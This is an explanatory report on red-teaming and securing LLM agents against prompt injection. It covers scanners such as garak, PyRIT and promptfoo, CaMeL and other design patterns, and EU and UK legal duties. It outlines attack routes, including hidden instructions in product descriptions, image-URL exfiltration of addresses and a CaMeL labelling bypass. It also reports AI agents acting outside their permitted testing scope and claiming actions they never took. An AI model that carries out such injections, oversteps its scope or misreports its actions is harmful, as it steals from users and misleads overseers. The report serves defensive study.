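Garak is a scanner that tries many attacks on a target and reports the ones that worked. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Each probe sends prompts meant to cause one kind of failure, such as leaking data, and a detector checks the replies for that failure. Some probes replay fixed attacks, while others adapt to the target. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt and reports the share that failed.

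That share can be hard to interpret. In one of NVIDIA's examples, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to instructions hidden in encoded text than an older GPT-3 model was. The older model probably couldn't decode most of the text, so it had no instructions to follow. An inexperienced user might conclude that the older model had better defences.

PyRIT, from Microsoft, specialises in attacks that take several messages. One language model writes a message, the target replies, another model scores the reply, and the first model uses the score to write its next message. An attack on the shop's assistant might begin with a question about the refund policy, go on to ask about exceptions, and then claim that a manager has approved a $400 refund.

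The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT automates such conversations well but can't observe an agent's real tool calls without extra programming. If the assistant paid the $400 and then wrote a polite refusal, PyRIT would record a successful defence. PyRIT also relies on an expert to set the goals and investigate the results. Many models refuse to write attacks, so the user has to find one that will. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that the tool may be too complex for beginners to benefit from fully.

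Evaluation tools such as promptfoo and DeepEval run a set of test cases, score the outputs and compare one version of a product with the next. The shop could use them to rerun all its tests, as it needs to after every change to its prompt or model. Dobslaw and colleagues compared these two tools with a third, Giskard, and found that none combined the results of repeated runs of the same input into one verdict. A user who wanted to require 20 runs without a forbidden refund had to program that rule separately. The three tools may have changed since 2025. Inspect, an open-source framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, can repeat each case and combine the scores.

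Mozilla.ai has tried to make testing simpler still, with a tool meant to require no knowledge of machine learning. Software engineers had told the company that they mostly tested AI features by hand. *AIssert* describes the tool, a wrapper that runs a Giskard scan against any web interface. The user writes a short file describing the format of the product's requests and replies, then runs one command. A team can add that command to its build pipeline, the automatic process that assembles and tests software after each change. Mozilla.ai presents AIssert as an experiment rather than a finished product, and its demonstration scans a storytelling game.

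| Tool | Owner | Main use | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Trying a stock of attacks | What to connect it to, which probes matter |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Attacks over several messages | The attacker's goal, which models attack and score |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | Evaluations, and attacks written for one product | What the product must not do |
| DeepEval | Confident AI | Scoring outputs, comparing versions | The cases and the passing score |
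| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Evaluations of models and agents | The tasks and scoring rules |
| AIssert | Mozilla.ai | Running Giskard from a build pipeline | The sample requests, how to read the report |

Large AI companies now own several of these tools. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, which has since joined the company and remains open source. Microsoft has built PyRIT into a testing service on its Foundry platform, where features for agents are in public preview.

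OpenAI also says that more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies rely on promptfoo's tools. That figure doesn't measure how many of their AI products anyone has scanned, because a company would count even if only one team had used the tools once.

### One scan of the support assistant

Promptfoo's *Getting started* describes a scan in enough detail to apply it to the shop. The engineer should use a test copy of the assistant, with made-up orders and a payment system that moves no real money, because some of the scan's attacks may succeed.

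1. **Describe the product.** The engineer writes down who uses the assistant, what it can reach and what it must not do. Customers may see only their own orders, for example, and any refund above $100 needs approval.
2. **Connect the target.** The engineer enters the web address where the test copy receives customers' emails.
3. **Choose plugins.** Each plugin generates malicious inputs of one kind, such as attempts to read another customer's data. The engineer adds the refund rule as a custom policy, and the tool writes attacks intended to break it.
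4. **Choose strategies.** These turn the basic inputs into stronger attacks, for instance by rewording a prompt until it works or spreading it over several messages.
5. **Run the scan.** Promptfoo generates several hundred inputs and sends them to the assistant, and a language model grades the replies.
6. **Read the report.** It sorts the failures by type and severity, and the engineer can open each one to see the input and the reply.

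The scan will produce a tidy report even if the engineer gets the first three steps wrong. A sample configuration in Promptfoo's documentation labels its target "customer-service-agent", but the target is only an OpenAI model. An engineer who copied it would test a model without the shop's orders, refund function or mail filter. The report might list attacks that the refund function would have blocked, and it would miss any weakness in the shop's own code.

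Even with the right address, the scan tests only attacks sent as customer emails, not those a dishonest seller could put in a product description. Promptfoo can also send its attacks through a custom script instead of a web address. The shop's script could insert each attack into a product description, send an ordinary customer question about that product, and return what the assistant did. Writing the script takes perhaps an hour, but an engineer who has never heard of indirect injection won't see the need for it.

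A vague description of the product also makes grading less reliable. If the engineer writes only "customer-service assistant", the grading model has no basis for marking a $150 refund as a failure. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls the description the most important part of the configuration and says that most false alarms come from descriptions with too little detail. It also recommends giving the grading model examples of good and bad replies. In one of the bad examples, the product says that it has booked a flight to Paris without authorisation. That reply doesn't prove that the flight was booked, since agents sometimes report actions they never took. For the same reason, the shop's script should return the payment records along with the reply.

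Choosing plugins also requires some idea of where the product is weak. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) demonstrates promptfoo on an application that tells the model each user's permissions and relies on it to enforce them. No ordinary code checks whether a user may run a given tool. NVISO's tester already understood this design and so chose three plugins that look for this kind of flaw. The shop would have the same weakness if its $100 limit existed only in the system prompt, but a beginner might not think to look for it.

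Even if the engineer avoids all these mistakes and none of 300 different attacks succeeds, the product may still be vulnerable. With garak's default of five tries per attack, an attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of going unnoticed. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the guide to another such tool, warns users: "Don't read a clean run as proof of safety." Its reasons are that a model does the scoring, the cases are finite and outputs vary. Someone who runs the scan because a manager wants a certificate may not read this warning.

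### Checking the steps inside an agent

A scan may show that the assistant paid a forbidden refund without showing how it happened. Structural testing examines the individual steps. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, by engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, combines three techniques:

- **Traces** record every step the agent takes in response to a message, including each call to the model or a tool and what came back.
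- **Simulated replies** are mocks of the model, which put the agent in the same situation every time.
- **Assertions** are statements about the trace that have to be true. If one is false, the test fails.

BMW's engineers used these techniques on an experimental assistant for drivers. In one test, a driver asks for winter tyres. The test uses simulated replies for the greeting and the vehicle check, then switches to the real model. The assertions check that the agent looks up free appointments and books one to have the tyres fitted. They don't check the wording of the reply, so the same test works in German or Chinese once somebody translates the driver's messages.

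The shop could test an injection in the same way. Simulated replies would make the assistant look up an order and open a product description containing hidden instructions, and the real model would then choose the next step. One assertion would check that the model never requests a refund above $100, and another that the payment system never pays such a refund without approval. If only the first fails, the attack worked on the model but the refund limit stopped the payment. If both fail, a real attack would have cost the shop money. Every run reaches the hidden instructions without the shop paying for the earlier model calls, so 300 runs of the test cost less than 300 whole conversations.

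The method makes such tests easier to write, but engineers still have to work out which ones to write. In another of BMW's published examples, a man gives his name and asks the agent to change his phone number, and the test passes if the agent makes the change. A security tester would add a case in which a stranger gives the same name. Thinking of that case is harder than writing it, which takes only a few more lines of code.

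### Tests that a program writes

HarnessTester looks for untested model-dependent code and has a language model write tests for it. Xiong and colleagues built it after finding that existing tests reached little of the model-dependent code in ten popular agents.

General-purpose test generators often fail to test a harness properly because they feed it impossible data. For example, a model's tool requests might always include the tool's name, its arguments and an identifying number. A test that leaves out the number may crash the harness in a way that no real model output would. HarnessTester instructs its model to respect such requirements and lets it look up the relevant definitions in the project's code. In two hours per project, it raised average line coverage of the model-dependent code from 44% to about 70%.

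Xiong and colleagues also tried HarnessTester on 250 bugs that the projects' existing tests had missed and developers had already fixed. They gave each test generator the old code and the bug's location. HarnessTester detected 43 bugs, a version without the special support for agent code detected 15, and the best general-purpose generators detected two.

HarnessTester did far better than the other tools, but it still missed 83% of the bugs even when given their locations. It used GPT-5-mini, a small and inexpensive model, so a stronger model might find more.

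The experiment also made false alarms look rarer than they would be in daily use. It counted a detection only if the test failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code, which automatically removed most false alarms. People checked the 50 remaining detections and found that seven were false. A developer looking for unknown bugs has no repaired version to compare with, so someone has to read each failed test and decide whether the product or the test is wrong. That takes a good understanding of the code.

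When Xiong and colleagues ran HarnessTester on current versions of the agents, they did this reading themselves and confirmed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. The model fees were about $82, or 67 cents per bug, not counting the researchers' time.

One of the new bugs was in the web-browsing agent Browser Use. The software is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before it saves a history of the agent's actions, but it failed to remove any secret stored in a list inside another list. HarnessTester wrote a test that put a fake secret there and searched the saved file for it. The developers have since fixed the bug.

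A tool like this could help a team that knows its product but has neglected its tests. But the tool's tests use mocks, so they can't show whether a malicious email would fool the real model.

### Can a model do the red teaming?

Many scanners already use a language model to write attacks, and some studies have compared automated attackers with people. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants in 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose their own approach, part of the difference may come from skill, since people who can program an attack may also be better at designing one.

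Nasr and colleagues reported the opposite in October 2025. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human red teamers in all of them. But the human figure combines the attempts of more than 500 contest participants, and a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. The shop can't recruit 500 attackers, so automated search may succeed in more cases than a single hired tester would.

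Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, which are probably better attackers. Success rates also don't measure how varied the attacks are. An automated attacker may find one trick that works, such as a fake approval from a manager, and then submit 100 versions of it. The shop could block that trick and still be vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* (2026), a method designed to find substantially different attacks, notes that nobody can compare coverage across existing automated methods, partly because some developers use unpublished collections of strategies.

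Researchers have measured AI systems more thoroughly at ordinary penetration testing, where the target is a computer network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared an AI agent called ARTEMIS with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS beat nine of them, and 82% of its reports were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But AI agents raised more false alarms than people did, and most of the other agents tested did worse than most of the professionals.

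*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people work with a model. The researchers paired 40 participants by penetration-testing experience and let one randomly chosen member of each pair use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. The researchers also had the same AI system attack the network once by itself.

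| | People alone | People with the AI system | The AI system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Had findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Highest score, weighted by severity | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Actions outside the permitted area | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

The random assignment makes this good evidence that access to a model helps people find more flaws. Working alone, the model reported more findings than the average participant with AI help, but all of them were in the outer part of the network, and people working with the model got further in. The model ran alone only once, though, and might have gone deeper on a second run. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) tested several penetration-testing agents, and none found every known flaw in one run.

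AI help didn't replace the best testers, since the highest scorer worked without it. The unaided group also found 16 flaws that nobody with AI help reported, including one rated critical and ten rated high. Yu and colleagues observed that people using the same AI system tended to follow similar routes through the network. A company that gave all its testers the same system might therefore find more flaws overall but consistently miss a few serious ones.

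Fifteen of the 20 people with AI help left the permitted area at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it, although four people accounted for most of the 505 actions outside it. Leaving the permitted area could mean attacking someone else's systems. The shop's assistant, for example, connects to a payment company and a model provider, and neither has agreed to an attack. A professional tester knows to agree on limits in writing and stay within them, but a beginner who tells an agent to "find every way to steal a refund" may not notice when it starts probing the payment company's servers.

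Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Even if AI systems could do all the technical work, 85% said they would want a person involved, most often to control risks and keep the test within its limits. Some of them earn their living from this work and so have a reason to want people involved, but the experiment supports their concern.

It is less certain how much an ordinary builder would gain when testing an AI assistant. An open port or a stolen password is a flaw on almost any network, but whether an assistant's $90 refund is a flaw depends on the shop's policy. The builder has to state that policy before a model can test whether the assistant follows it.

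### Fixing what the tools find

Developers kept up with the bugs HarnessTester found. Of the 88 new ones, 11 were in a project that had closed to new reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77, and 64 had a fix or a proposed fix by the time Xiong and colleagues submitted their paper. But the researchers had checked every bug before reporting it, and no project received more than 15 new ones. If testing becomes easy, repairs may become the bottleneck, because maintainers who receive hundreds of unchecked reports might not keep up so well.

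At the shop, a scan might return 40 emails that each triggered a forbidden refund. An inexperienced engineer might treat them as 40 separate flaws and add each email's wording to the mail filter, when a single limit in the refund function would block all the refunds.

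## Can safer designs and legal duties do what individual skill does not?

The online shop's refund limit works even if its engineers have never heard of prompt injection. Researchers and companies have tried to turn this kind of protection into design rules that any builder could follow. If the rules work, a builder could make a fairly safe product without learning to write malicious emails. Laws could also help by making companies test their products or hire someone who can.

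### Three abilities that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The shop's support assistant has all three, because it can look up customers' addresses, reads text that strangers wrote, and sends replies.

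Data can also leak by less obvious routes than an email to the attacker. For example, a seller's hidden instructions could make the assistant add an image to its reply to a customer, with the customer's home address in the image's URL. When the customer's mail program fetches the image, it sends the home address to the seller's server.

Taking away any one of the three abilities stops this kind of theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the weakness, including ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. He has little faith in filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed.

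The trifecta covers stolen data but not stolen money, and a thief who wants a forbidden refund doesn't need anyone's address. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, it advises, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
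- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change something or communicate externally.

The payment system is sensitive and a refund changes something, so the assistant has all three. The shop could redesign it in several ways:

| Redesign | What hidden instructions can no longer do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't open orders or pay refunds | Steal money or addresses | Everything except answers to general questions |
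| Staff approve every refund and reply | Cause harm, unless a person misses it | Much of the time the assistant saved |
| Staff approve only refunds above $100 | Trigger a large refund | A little staff time, and protection against small thefts |
| The model that reads emails has no tools | Choose an action or an amount | Flexibility with unusual requests |

In the last design, the model reads the email and fills in a form with the order number and one of five reasons for the complaint. Ordinary code rejects any other answer, checks that the order belongs to the customer, takes the price from the order and applies the refund policy. A dishonest customer can still claim that an intact kettle arrived cracked, as they could with a human employee, but can't inflate the refund to $400. The form can't have a comment field that another model reads later, because an attacker could use it to pass instructions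 to that model.

Staff approval is easier to add but less reliable. Meta warns that people may confirm requests blindly, and an employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day will probably stop reading the requests. The approval screen should show the order itself as well as the assistant's explanation, since an attacker may have influenced the explanation.

Meta also lets an agent swap one property for another during a session. For example, an agent could search the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the company's files. The rule doesn't address an agent's ordinary mistakes, so it wouldn't have stopped the airline chatbot from misstating the bereavement policy.

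### Six ways to limit an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

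| Pattern | On the support assistant | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as sending a return form or an order link, and never reads the result | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model decides which steps to take before it reads a product description | Change the wording of the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each email and answers only whether it reports damage | Get one email misclassified |
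| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools. Another, without tools, reads untrusted text, and the planner passes its results on without seeing them | Corrupt the results |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes the reply | Influence which query runs |

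Context minimisation would have helped the dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1. It would have removed the customer's demand for that price from the context before the model wrote its answer.

Plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute all need a trustworthy starting instruction. If that instruction is the customer's own email, a dishonest customer can shape the plan. The shop would have to supply its own instruction, such as "answer this email under the refund policy". If the steps are the same for every email, an engineer may as well write them in ordinary code.

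Choosing a pattern takes some skill too. In their example of a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider injection through the retailer's own data unlikely because employees wrote it. They therefore concentrate on what customers type, and suggest context minimisation as one of several patterns. An engineer at the shop who copied this solution would delete the customer's email but keep the seller's product description and any instructions hidden in it.

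The paper uses reasoning to compare these designs and doesn't measure how many attacks each one stops. Measurements exist for CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

### What CaMeL protects and what it costs

CaMeL combines code-then-execute with rules about where data may go. Willison (2025) explains the mechanism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a customer's latest email to the shop contains a photo and a supplier's address, and an employee tells an assistant to send the photo from that email to the supplier.

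1. A privileged model, which sees only the employee's request, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. The program fetches the email and passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and only extracts the address.
3. The interpreter that runs the program labels the address as coming from an email.
4. Before sending the photo, the interpreter checks the shop's policy. If the address belongs to a known supplier, the photo goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the employee.

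Willison's dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, did not include the labels or the policy check. In that version, instructions in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the system would send the photo there.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with its policies off and on. They used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the data an agent reads, and two language models:

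| | GPT-5.2, policies off | GPT-5.2, policies on | MiMo-v2.5, policies off | MiMo-v2.5, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

About 99% of the attacks failed even with the policies off. In two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the program for that task would normally never call. Some attacks would probably have failed against the same models even without CaMeL. Turning on the policies stopped the attacks that had still succeeded, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The exact reduction is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, each run three times.

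*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar trade-off on a larger set of tasks. None of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design completed 59 and stopped nearly as many attacks. Both papers present rivals to CaMeL, so their developers may have set up their own systems more carefully than they set up CaMeL.

Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover safely because they require the agent to act on untrusted text. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and make the payment it describes. A policy that blocks payments based on untrusted files also blocks payment of legitimate bills. The shop has the same problem when a customer emails a new delivery address, because the assistant has to use it even though it is untrusted.

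Garby and colleagues handle such cases with an explicit step that marks untrusted data as acceptable, so a reviewer can see where the program takes a risk. Their agent withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, someone had replaced the contents of the file that the agent was supposed to follow. Labels can record where the payment request came from, but they can't show whether it is fraudulent.

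They also found that a program can get around CaMeL's labelling by skipping a step. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and a later step changes it to "no" unless the customer's account balance is high. If the balance is high, that step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret. The program may then send it to anyone, even though "yes" reveals that the balance is high. Few engineers who installed such a system would notice this flaw.

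Connecting safe components can also produce an unsafe system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted instructions in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the data to an outsider.

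Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent was protected separately, and never when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel. That channel made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest models. Such designs may therefore reduce usefulness less as models improve.

An imitation of CaMeL may not provide any protection. *INFUSE* (2026) applied CaMeL's central idea as a simple gate on an agent's commands and found no measurable drop in successful attacks. Its adaptation of Progent, another permission system, did no better overall and reduced useful work by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, but a builder who reads about CaMeL and writes a quick version would also be relying on an adaptation.

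### What the builder still has to know

These designs replace the skill of attacking a model with decisions that an engineer can make once and keep when the model changes. The builder still has to get the decisions right:

| Approach | What the builder has to work out |
|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Which text is untrusted, and every route by which data can leave |
| Rule of Two | Which systems are sensitive, and whether the people approving actions can spot a bad one |
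| Design patterns | Who might attack, and how little freedom the product needs |
| CaMeL | Correct labels for every source, and policies that block theft without blocking the work |

An engineer could easily mislabel the shop's data by marking everything in its database as trusted, including the product descriptions that outside sellers wrote. Even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

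Platforms could make some of these decisions for everyone. If a payment company rejects any refund larger than the original payment, a fooled assistant can't refund $400 for a $40 kettle, even if nobody at the shop has considered the risk. But many controls check only who is making a request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

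Agents that builders can download today vary a lot in this respect. In Dai and colleagues' sample, 156 of 157 popular projects could send data or trigger actions outside the project. The reviewers found approval controls in 143 of these but permission rules in only 102. Where a project has only approval controls, its safety depends on users reading each request. In 127 projects, many of them also among the 156, extensions could add new tools. The reviewers found no permission rules in 30 of these 127.

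Users can easily complete the trifecta by adding extensions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets users combine tools from different makers. Willison describes a single GitHub connector that could read strangers' bug reports, access private code and publish the results. Meta suggests that each tool could carry a label showing which of the Rule of Two's three properties it has, so that software could block a dangerous combination or ask for approval. This would protect users who have never heard of the rule, if toolmakers label their tools correctly.

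Vendors also have reasons to choose convenient defaults. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its programming agent on several plans. In this mode, the agent asks for approval less often. If users were already approving everything, they may have lost little protection.

### Which rules bind an ordinary builder?

The European Union's AI Act covers small builders as well as the companies that train models. It treats anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name as a provider. Anyone who uses one professionally is a deployer, so the shop is both. Even if the shop is outside the EU, the Act applies to it if people in the EU receive the assistant's replies.

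The shop's clearest duty under the Act concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. EU lawmakers weakened this duty in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both versions. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff were sufficiently AI literate. Now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but needn't guarantee anyone a particular level.

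According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed dropping the duty on companies, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a version of it. The Commission's guidance prescribes no curriculum, test or certificate, as the think tank interface notes in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*. Before the amendment, the Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. A general talk about chatbots might satisfy the duty, but it wouldn't teach an engineer to test a product description.

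The Act's duties on security and testing are much stronger, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their use or output. They also need written procedures for testing before, during and after development. The Act's list of attacks includes inputs designed to make a model err, but doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

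These duties don't apply yet. The July amendment moved the start for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. A company that sells a résumé-screening tool has another year to prepare. A refund assistant for kettles is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may matter more to the shop. Since 2018, it has required companies that handle personal data to secure it and, where appropriate, to have a process for regularly testing their security measures. The shop's assistant handles names and home addresses, so testing whether it leaks them can fall under this duty, even though the regulation does not mention language models.

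Britain has chosen a voluntary approach. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Its 13 principles apply to developers and operators but not to vendors that sell only models, as Jackson (2025) explains in *UK Announces ‘World-First’ Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI*. The shop is therefore part of the code's main audience. Security training should include AI, according to the text in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes code of practice for cyber security of AI* lists appropriate testing among the principles.

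*Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, from the British science and technology ministry (DSIT), reports that 80% of the 123 respondents who commented on the draft supported the plan for a code followed by an international standard. A company can support a voluntary code without following it, so the figure doesn't show how many companies follow it.

| Rule | Binds the shop in December 2026? | What it requires on testing |
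|---|---|---|
| AI Act, literacy | Yes, if it serves the EU | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Procedures before, during and after development |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Yes, if it serves the EU | Regular tests of security measures, where appropriate |
| UK code of practice | No, voluntary | Appropriate testing and evaluation |
| NIST guidance | No, voluntary | Describes attacks and ways to reduce them |
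| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | No, they address large frontier developers | Nothing for the shop |

A voluntary code can still become binding through a contract. A supermarket chain that wants to use the shop's assistant can make compliance with the British code a condition of the deal.

### Would a duty to test help?

The shop may lose nothing when its assistant leaks a customer's address. A fine could give it a reason to prevent leaks, but only if somebody finds out about them. Suppose testing costs $15,000 and would prevent a leak that a regulator has a 2% chance of discovering. The fine would have to be $750,000 for the expected penalty to equal the cost of testing. Successful injections often go unnoticed, so the chance of discovery could be lower than 2%.

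A duty to test avoids this problem, because an inspector can ask to see the tests before anything goes wrong. It could also settle who is responsible, which some organisations in Zeltser's survey hadn't decided. The AI Act, for example, will require providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Engineers who know what to test would have a stronger case when they ask for time to do it. In the password storage experiments, simply asking for security had a large effect, and employers couldn't easily ignore a request backed by law.

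The main objection is that companies may test only to satisfy an auditor. The shop could scan the bare model instead of the assistant every quarter and file the report. An auditor would need to understand prompt injection to notice the mistake. A duty to test therefore also requires skilled auditors, who may be as scarce as skilled builders.

Earlier security rules give some reason to worry that companies could meet legal duties without being secure. The payment card industry requires shops to meet a detailed security standard. The American retailer Target said auditors had certified it under that standard in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from its systems. This case shows that a company can pass an audit and still be vulnerable to a very large theft, though one case can't show whether the standard prevented others. Training rules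 can also be reduced to paperwork. One developer in Ryan and colleagues' survey only had to read a document and sign it.

Cost is another objection. Smaller companies argued that a uniform literacy standard was disproportionate, and interface attributes the weaker wording of the EU duty partly to them. The AI Act lets small companies scale their quality procedures to their size, provided they still meet the level of protection it requires.

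The Act's term "resilient" is also hard to apply because nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection. A strict reading might rule out every hiring tool that reads applicants' own text, while a lenient one might allow a filter that an attacker can defeat by rewording a sentence. The duty has never applied, so nobody yet knows which reading regulators will choose.

A duty about design would be easier to check. An inspector with no experience of attacking models could send a $5,000 refund request to a test copy of the payment function and see whether it holds the payment. None of the rules in the table sets a refund limit for the shop. Lawmakers would have to write separate limits for payments, medical records and many other uses, and some would fit badly. A $100 cap makes sense for a shop that sells kettles, but at a furniture shop it would send nearly every refund to a person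 for approval.
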